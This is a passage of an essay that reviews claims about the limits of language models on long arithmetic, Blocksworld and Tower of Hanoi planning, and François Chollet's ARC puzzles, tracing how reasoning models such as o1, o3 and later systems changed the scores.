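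They backed it with a mathematical argument about errors. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and *c* the chance that a calculation which has gone wrong gets back to the right value at the next step. If *s*ₙ is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then at best

*s*ₙ = (1 − ε − *c*) × *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

In a long calculation, the probability that the model is right settles at *c* / (*c* + ε), the same expression that limits LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. Dziri and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from it because they took *c* to be far smaller than ε, reasoning that a model working from a wrong intermediate result would reach the right value only by coincidence. If ε is 1 per cent and *c* is 0.01 per cent, the model ends up right about 1 per cent of the time.

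That assumption is fair only for a model that does not check its work. The proposition is still correct, but it does not imply that a model that checks its work will fail.

### What models score now

Models have since got much better at long multiplication:

- In late 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. GPT-4o had already struggled with four.
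- Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5, on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that did not reason before answering were very poor at multiplication. On average they got no more than 60 per cent of the digits right before their first mistake. Models did better only when they could write long chains of thought.
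- In a June 2026 update to an informal test, sanand0 (2025), in *LLM Mental Math*, reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered 35 out of 35 multiplications correctly, including a nine-digit by nine-digit one.

The test by Kreitner and colleagues is the most informative because it compares answers with and without long reasoning. They generated the numbers at random, and there are far too many possible pairs for a model to have memorised the products. They told the models not to use calculators, and the written reasoning looked like calculation by hand. Outsiders cannot check whether models such as GPT-5 followed that instruction, so Kreitner and colleagues treat those models' scores as an upper bound.

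The 2026 test is weaker evidence because the tester does not say whether tools were switched off, and the answer to its hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known curiosity that can be found on the web. In the first run, in May 2025, no model was marked correct on that problem. The tester later found that the programming language JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

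Dziri and colleagues blamed the autoregressive design, but reasoning models are autoregressive transformers too, and they multiply successfully by writing out steps. Dziri and colleagues could fairly reply that they were talking about *instructing* a model to write steps, whereas developers train reasoning models to do it well. But that difference is in how the models are trained, so it doesn't support blaming the design.

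A later study also suggests that the problem was the training. According to University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, researchers trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. With standard training, the models got less than 1 per cent right. The article concludes that a model with no way to store intermediate results gets stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". Models trained with another method, which teaches them to carry out the steps internally, got 100 per cent right. A second University of Chicago article reports that a two-layer model, which had failed completely, reached 99 per cent after one addition to its training taught it to keep track of partial results.

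Models still calculate very inefficiently. Kreitner and colleagues found that they wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, which a pocket calculator does instantly.

Models also still made mistakes in long additions in early 2026. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked them to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and "write just the answer". GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most of their errors came from misaligning digits or carrying incorrectly.

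Carrying is hard for a system that writes from left to right, because it has to settle the first digit before it has written any of the later ones. The sum 3,456 + 6,543 is 9,999, but adding one to the last digit of either number makes the answer 10,000 and changes every digit. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were largely independent, so the chance of a correct answer falls as (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of columns in which a carry is borderline and *p* is the chance of an error in each. This is LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, and it fits rather well here because a model that writes only digits has no room to notice a mistake and go back. Gemini did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

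### What the researchers say their results cover

Hahn noted in the 2019 paper itself that, for any maximum length, someone can build a transformer that handles parity perfectly on shorter inputs, and that the results need not be conclusive evidence of practical limits. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the limit on answers given in one pass, and within about a year proved how a chain of thought removes it.

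Dziri does not seem to have withdrawn the sentence about step-by-step solutions, but she sounded less certain when Quanta Magazine interviewed her in January 2025, a few months after the release of o1. She said that models "might not be able to reason beyond what they have seen" on hard tasks, and that if researchers worked out how models reason, "we can probably fix them". The magazine limited her team's finding to models trained only to predict the next word, which it said were most models. This would exclude even GPT-4, because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback.

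According to the same article's subheading, recent results suggest "a hard limit" to the models' abilities. The article bases this partly on work by Binghui Peng, who studied questions that join two facts, such as when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. Peng and his colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot answer such questions reliably if its parameter count is below a threshold that grows with the range of possible questions. They later proved a limit for models with many layers. Peng said that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that if the problems grow too, they become hard again.

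So every model has some problem that is too big for it, as does any computer with finite memory and any person with limited time. It doesn't follow that the same problem is too big for every model, which is what people claim when they say that language models will never count the letters in a word or multiply two four-digit numbers.

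## Planning with blocks and the Tower of Hanoi

Multiplying two numbers requires a model to follow a known procedure without error, and planning also requires it to choose among possible actions and foresee what each one will allow or prevent. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued since 2022 that language models cannot plan. Yann LeCun has said the same, but Kambhampati's group has collected the evidence by testing successive generations of models on problems about toy blocks.

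### One problem under two sets of names

In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI planning, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time, and it can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, include a problem with four blocks. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to get orange onto red. Four actions are enough:

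1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

GPT-4's plan also moved the red block to the table, which was unnecessary. It still passed, because any plan that obeys the rules and reaches the goal counts as correct.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names. If *a* is the yellow block, *b* the orange one and *c* the red one, the plan becomes:

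1. Feast object a from object b.
2. Succumb object a.
3. Attack object b.
4. Overcome object b from object c.

The words for facts change as well. "Harmony" means that the hand is empty, and "object a craves object b" means that *a* is on top of *b*. The prompt gives every rule in these terms, for instance that attacking an object requires harmony, so a solver has all the information it needs. The new words make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions using only the stated rules, but they remove any help a solver could get from what people have written about blocks.

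### From "still can't plan" to "cannot"

Kambhampati's wording grew stronger over two years. His group's claims in 2022 and 2023 were about the models of the day. Its first paper on the subject, in June 2022, was titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and a later version calls models ineffective "as of right now". In May 2023, after testing GPT-4, the group concluded in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that models "can't plan even in a simple common sense domain in the autonomous mode".

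In February 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that models that write one token after another "cannot, by themselves, do planning". They wrote that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This claim of impossibility covers models of any size, although elsewhere in the paper they only called such abilities "unlikely".

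A month later, Kambhampati (2024) was more careful, writing in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that "nothing that I have read, verified, or done" gave him a compelling reason to believe that language models plan. He thought they did "approximate retrieval" instead, piecing together answers that resemble text they have seen. He compared this to candidates answering the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning at first, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

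The scores at the time fitted this explanation well. On 600 problems with three to five blocks, after seeing one worked example, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 produced a correct plan 6.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 34.3 per cent of the time. The February 2023 version of the planning study gives a preliminary human score of 78 per cent. When the names were disguised, GPT-4's score fell to 4.3 per cent with a worked example, and without one it solved one problem in 600.

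People would presumably also do worse if the actions were called "feast" and "succumb", so the drop alone doesn't prove much. Kambhampati's group also ran a more convincing experiment. They gave GPT-4 a key to the disguise, explaining that "harmony" means an empty hand and so on, and suggested that it translate the problem into blocks, solve it and translate the answer back. A person with that key should do nearly as well as on the original problems. GPT-4 could translate and could solve a third of the plain problems, but it solved only 10 per cent of the disguised ones with the key.

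Kambhampati had good evidence that the models of 2023 and early 2024 planned poorly and relied heavily on familiar words, but much less evidence that language models cannot plan. He and LeCun both argued from the constant time a model spends on each token, but a model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens. Kambhampati's group knew this objection and had tried chain-of-thought prompts, which they found largely ineffective for planning.

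### The test of o1

OpenAI released early versions of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had run their tests on the larger one, o1-preview, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024).

| Test | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 problems with three to five blocks | 63% | 98% |
| The same problems with misleading names | 4% | 53% |
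| The same problems with random strings as names | 0% | 37% |
| 110 longer problems with 6 to 20 blocks | not reported | 24% |
| Recognising that a problem has no solution (100 problems) | about 0% | 27% |

The random strings, such as "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" for an action, were a check on contamination, because the misleading names had been public for two years. The lower score suggests that o1-preview got some help from having seen the misleading names before, or from the fact that they were real words. It still solved over a third of the problems, and no earlier model had solved any.

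The longer problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. Valmeekam and colleagues also made some problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal, such as having C on D and D on C at once. In 54 per cent of these cases, o1-preview still produced a full plan. It sometimes gave odd justifications for these plans, in one case that being somewhere above a block met the goal of being directly on it. When the names were random strings, it also labelled 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems impossible.

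Running a hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 experiments in less than a week. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 Blocksworld problems, under every set of names, in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added two kinds of problem. o1-preview solved 94 per cent of the Logistics problems, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and 52 per cent when the names were disguised. It solved only 12.7 per cent of the Sokoban problems, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, though the earlier model that had done best on Blocksworld solved none of them.

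They also connected o1-preview to a verifier, a program that checks each plan and reports any errors. Kambhampati had been recommending this arrangement for ordinary language models. On the longer Blocksworld problems, the score rose from 24 to 98 per cent after seven rounds. Extra attempts alone would not explain this increase. If every attempt had an independent 24 per cent chance of success, seven attempts would solve about 85 per cent of the problems (1 − 0.76⁷), and fewer if some problems were harder than others. So o1-preview was probably using the verifier's feedback.

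### "Large reasoning models"

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1's performance "a quantum improvement" and described it as the first real progress on the disguised problems. They noted that the early version seemed to have a cap on its hidden reasoning, which might be holding its scores down. But they called o1 a "large reasoning model", or LRM, "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models, and did not conclude that a language model had learned to plan. This distinction allowed them to repeat in their title that language models still can't plan.

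Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a "large reasoning model" after it had succeeded at the blocks task. They said they were following OpenAI, but the announcement they quote only calls o1 the start of a new series of reasoning models. OpenAI's technical post on o1, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, described it as a new large language model.

Part of the reasoning behind the name is older, though. In a footnote to the February 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues warned readers thinking of chain-of-thought prompts or "training with step-by-step data" that these change the nature of the original prompt or training. They also wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism from models unless developers trained them on "corrections data" as well as correct data. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought supplies something close to that. Kambhampati deserves credit for saying,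 before o1 existed, which change in training might make a difference.

However, his argument for "cannot" applied to systems that take constant time to produce each token, which include o1 as well as GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that o1 might do something more when it answers a question, perhaps trying several chains of thought and selecting among them. They called this speculation because OpenAI kept the design secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with its weights and an account of its training. R1 is still a transformer that writes one token after another, so a model does not need a new kind of architecture to get these gains.

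The claim that language models without this training plan badly has held up better than the broader claim that no model of this design can plan by itself. The AI researcher François Chollet later reclassified another OpenAI model in a similar way.

The points about cost and guarantees are sound as advice. Anyone who can describe a problem formally should use Fast Downward, which is cheaper and never returns an invalid plan. Kambhampati also held this standard before o1, writing in March 2024 that a hunch isn't reasoning unless the reasoner can establish that it is correct. But a person can plan at some expense and without offering guarantees. People got 22 per cent of their Blocksworld answers wrong, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot plan.

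Kambhampati has since turned to what the chains of thought mean. In April 2025, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling the intermediate tokens "thinking" confuses people about how the models work. They may be right, but whether the plans are correct is a separate question.

### Language models against the best planners

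The planning researchers Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the most demanding comparison so far in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, based on an international planning competition. PlanBench's basic Blocksworld set stops at five blocks and 16 steps, whereas the new problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

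| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

A lead of 11 problems out of 360 is small enough to be luck, and the planners had only 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. But even a tie with a competition winner is far better than should be possible on Kambhampati's account. GPT-4.1, a recent model without o1's kind of training, solved very few problems, which supports his group's view that this training caused the improvement.

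The random names are the harder test of the retrieval explanation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems with them than with normal names. Corrêa and colleagues read its chains of thought and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight types of problem, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure alone. It might have solved those using what it had learned about them in training. It never identified the other four types, but random names reduced the number it solved there by only seven.

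A sceptic could still say that the models apply recipes, since in Blocksworld Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, needs no search and moves each block at most twice. But it requires keeping track of the blocks accurately over hundreds of steps, and choosing a reliable method is sensible when any valid plan will do. Search matters more in Sokoban, where a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The gap was wider in Rovers, a domain about managing resources, where Gemini solved 16 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

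Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a model could find a valid plan. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Those planners also typically take seconds on one processor core, while R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Other recent work is less favourable to the models. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine of them with Fast Downward on five kinds of problem and concluded that even the best did not plan robustly. A year later, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still described language models as brittle on planning tests, though the studies it cites for this date from 2024 and 2025. It also analyses statistically which planning questions the same models tend to get right. The pattern fits two distinct abilities better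 than one general skill, so a model may be good at one part of planning and poor at another.

### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple made a broader case against reasoning models, using a different set of puzzles, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). They chose puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step while the rules stayed the same. The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

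To move *n* disks, a player first has to move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest number of moves, this gives

T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

Since one disk takes one move, T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, but the method never changes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored close to zero. Shojaee and colleagues were more surprised that the models wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. They were also more surprised that accuracy did not improve when the prompt gave the models the method for solving the puzzle and they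 only had to carry it out.

*The Illusion of Thinking* concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Most of the paper reports failures by particular models, and this conclusion is hedged, but readers took it as a judgment of the technology in general. Gary Marcus encouraged that reading in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published on BLOG@CACM, where he called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" and its overall argument "undeniably powerful". He acknowledged one weakness in it, that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

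The result about the supplied method fits Marcus's long-held view that neural networks do not learn rules they can apply to anything. But his reading is hard to combine with Kambhampati's defence. Kambhampati's group had declared that models of the kind that failed Apple's puzzles were not ordinary language models. Counting their failure at eight disks against language models means also counting their success at Blocksworld in favour.

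### The dispute over output limits and river crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely read objection, appeared within days. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He first argued that models can write only a limited amount of text. Listing one move takes about ten tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
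|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have listed the moves for 13 or more disks within the output limit, so failures at those sizes prove nothing. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the list is short. The first version of Lawsen's comment explained this by assuming that a model rewrites the entire list at every step, which would use up the limit at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the comment. He then argued that models choose to stop early, and cited an output that ended, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

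Some outputs did end like that, and scoring them as failures of reasoning was unfair. But such outputs don't explain most of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes the failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences, which are mistakes rather than attempts to save space.

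Lawsen also raised the possibility that long answers fail for purely statistical reasons, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. That doesn't fit the results either. A model that solves five disks 98 per cent of the time would solve eight disks about 85 per cent of the time if its error rate per move stayed the same (0.98 to the power 255/31). The real models did far worse, so they must have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens was to blame, but DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed without it, and slightly sooner.

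Lawsen's second objection is correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. Apple had included such cases and given the models zero for not solving them. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They understated the problem, writing that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs.

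They also pointed out that the models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. They were right, and the unsolvable cases added nothing to the finding. But that failure undermines the idea that the length of a solution measures how hard a puzzle is for a model. A model that could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi went wrong by about the fifth move of a river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so models had trained on few of them. If so, more training might help, and the barrier is less fundamental than their conclusion implies.

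Finally, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy", although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that this would show little, because such programs are probably in the training data, and compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. Their objection is reasonable, because writing out a famous program shows that a model knows or has memorised the method, while Apple was asking whether the model could carry it out.

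*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a critique by someone who reproduced some of the results, gives a balanced assessment. It finds several of the observations interesting but argues that they do not support the claim about fundamental limits. Later results support this view. Corrêa and colleagues report that the newest models write valid plans of several hundred steps without tools, and that GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts, which is longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The plan was for a different puzzle, so it does not show that GPT-5 can solve the Tower of Hanoi, but GPT-5 could not have produced it if it were generally unable to carry out long sequences of steps.

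### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues describe a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

In MAKER, a program calls the model afresh for each move and gives it only the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow. The rule is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next call. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long puzzles, calls this approach "atomic decomposition" and notes that it prevents errors from building up in the text a model is reading.

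One wrong move would still ruin the solution, so the program asks for each move several times and takes a vote. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of the others by a set number of votes, *k*. It also throws out answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these tend to come from a model that has become confused. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the chance that the wrong move wins is

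1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

Suppose *p* is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. With a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion votes, and the whole run has roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of being perfect. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the model made the same mistake every time it saw a particular position, voting would select the wrong move.

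Meyerson and colleagues do not think they have refuted Apple's results for a model working alone. They accept that a model which must get every step right will almost surely fail if there are enough steps. But their run helps explain why the models in Apple's experiment failed even when given the method. A weaker model followed a method for over a million moves when a program kept track of the position, so the difficulty probably lay in managing a long calculation within one answer. The run also shows that a system built to catch errors can keep them from accumulating, even if every model in it sometimes makes mistakes.

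This result does not refute Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot work out a plan by themselves. The prompt contained the strategy and the program tracked the disks' positions, so the model only had to apply a two-part rule to one position at a time. Gemini's 231 solutions to problems with random names are much better evidence against his claim.

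## François Chollet's grid puzzles

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, designed puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule, whereas Kambhampati's prompts stated every rule a plan had to obey. Chollet introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Five years later, while working at Google, he said language models could not solve them. He had kept some of the puzzles secret, so researchers could test that claim fairly on later models.

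### Finding the rule

In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the first grid of each pair is three squares by three, with some squares coloured and the rest black. The second is nine by nine, made up of nine blocks the size of the small grid. Each block is a copy of the whole small grid if the small grid's square in that position is coloured, and all black otherwise. Language models often receive such grids as digits, with one digit for each colour. If the rows of the small grid are 077, 777 and 077, the top row of the large one is 000077077.

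Most people see this rule within a minute, although they have probably never seen it before. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles by hand to compare people and machines without relying on language or acquired knowledge. A solver needs only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

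Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By this definition, a high score is weak evidence of intelligence if the system has practised on nearly identical tasks.

### "Even children can do them but LLMs cannot"

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest offering a million dollars for a solution. Chollet explained his view that day to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He said a language model stores many small programs and applies the one that fits the prompt. No stored program fits an ARC puzzle, so the solver must build a new one from familiar parts. "Even children can do them but LLMs cannot," he said, and added that this was true even of models with 100,000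 times more knowledge than a person.

The scores at the time supported his claim. GPT-3 had scored 0, GPT-4 close to 0 and GPT-4o 5 per cent. Average people scored about 85 per cent. Years earlier, simple programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules had scored up to 50 per cent.

Patel suggested that the models were struggling with the format, since a person would also find it hard to spot a pattern in a string of digits. Chollet replied that the grids are small and use only ten symbols. He added that a language model fine-tuned on some of the puzzles can solve small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids. This is a good answer to Patel's objection, and it makes unfamiliarity the more likely cause.

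"LLMs cannot" is a claim about the models of 2024. Chollet also made a forecast, with several conditions:

- He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 per cent within a year, but did not rule it out.
- A high score would mean less if developers had trained the model on puzzles made to anticipate the test. With hundreds of millions of generated puzzles, he said, "you can always cheat".
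- Models could do much better if they adapted while solving. The researcher Jack Cole had got about 35 per cent from a small language model by training it on millions of generated puzzles and then training it further on each test puzzle's own examples. Without that last step, Chollet said, such a model gets 1 or 2 per cent.
- He would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new.

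Patel asked whether a score of 80 per cent in a year would put AI on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, though he wanted the model not to have been trained specifically for the test.

They disagreed most clearly about how hard it would be to add the missing ability. Patel said many people who believe in scaling expected to get it by putting something like reinforcement learning on top of a large model, which they saw as relatively straightforward. Chollet said it was neither straightforward nor a technical detail, but "everything."

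Many AI experts shared his doubts about scaling. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, cites a March 2025 report on a survey of 475 AI experts, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

### o3's two scores

Six months after the interview, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 puzzles that were not in the public sets.

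| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | about $27 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

ARC Prize later worked out these costs from the price of a related model. The first published figures were lower. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that 400 public puzzles cost $6,677 at the lower setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

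At the higher setting, o3 scored above 80 per cent, a level Chollet had doubted a language model would reach within a year. It also scored 2.5 points above his figure for average people, but a lead that small on 100 puzzles could easily be luck.

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 per cent of the 400 public training puzzles, or about 300. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside the company could say how much it had helped.

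The practice breaks Chollet's condition if his words are taken strictly. But it was far less than the millions of generated puzzles he had warned about, and his own account of Cole's model suggests that practice alone achieves little. That model had trained on millions of puzzles and still got almost nothing right until it could adapt to each new one, though it was tiny, and a larger model might learn more from the same practice. The practice also makes the comparison with GPT-4o uneven, since GPT-4o probably had none. Some of the rise from 5 to 76 per cent may have come from knowing what ARC puzzles look like.

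### What Chollet conceded and what he guessed

In the analysis that ARC Prize published with the scores, Chollet called o3 "a system capable of adapting to tasks it has never encountered before", which was the ability he had told Patel would change his mind. He wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. He reported that o3 had been trained on ARC puzzles but did not use this to dismiss the result, and he denied that o3 had succeeded by brute force alone.

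Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with the higher compute, it could not solve about 9 per cent of the public evaluation set.

Chollet did not concede that a language model had done the task. He wrote that o3 had fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", and that its improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything". Three months earlier, Kambhampati's group had similarly put o1 in a separate category from language models.

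Chollet thought o3 solved a puzzle by searching through many possible chains of thought, each a candidate program written in ordinary language. In his account, a second model presumably judged which chains looked promising, and o3 backed up and tried other branches when one failed. He compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind that explores a tree of possible moves.

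Chollet had little evidence for this account, and he wrote that "we can only speculate" about how o3 works. He pointed to the jump in scores and to a 2023 interview in which the head of DeepMind hinted at research along these lines. He also thought that searching an enormous number of paths explained why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle.

ARC Prize's own figures suggest that o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle at the higher setting simply because it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times. It produced 5.7 billion tokens over 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 per attempt. At the lower setting, with six attempts per puzzle, it produced 33.5 million tokens, which is also about 56,000 per attempt. A reasoning model can write a chain of thought that long straight through, without a second model to guide it. Making many attempts and choosing among the answers is a kind of search,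 but a much cruder one than AlphaZero's.

These figures don't rule out a cleverer search within each attempt. But DeepSeek's R1 soon showed that a model can make such gains without a new architecture. Chollet did not know o3's architecture, so he could not have known that it caused the gains. The scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o better support another claim in his analysis, that training bigger versions of the same models on more data was not enough.

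Chollet also had to broaden his idea of adaptation. In June he had complained that a language model is frozen while people use it, and he had praised Cole for changing the model's parameters during the test. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3's parameters were frozen too, and only the text it was writing changed. The broader idea is fair, because he had mainly asked for a new program built on the spot, and a chain of thought can be one. But the people Patel described had made the better forecast. Within six months, OpenAI had done roughly what they expected, using reinforcement learning on top of a language model, and the approach had worked on Chollet's own test.

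The public never got to use the system that earned these scores. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was a different version.

### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC Prize renamed the original test ARC-AGI-1 and released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test has the same format but harder puzzles. In his o3 analysis, Chollet had predicted from early data that o3 might score under 30 per cent on it even at high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95 per cent.

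Progress was slow at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists a top contest score of 24.03 per cent, from a team that generated many practice puzzles and built on an earlier system that trains itself during the test. ARC Prize reported that the entry cost only 20 cents per puzzle. For 2026, ARC Prize set a target of 85 per cent and announced that this would be the puzzles' last year as an official contest (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*).

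Four teams passed the target. Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored highest, at 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results of 4 December. These results are weaker evidence about language models than o3's, because the contest was open to systems of any kind. One entrant trained a model with only 76 million parameters from scratch and scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner had scored on the private puzzles.

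ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The player has to press buttons, watch what changes, work out the goal and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve all of the games.

The scores depend on the harness that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. A "provider adapter" instead preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. The scores below come from ARC Prize, Faisal and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report on Astra's release.

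| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

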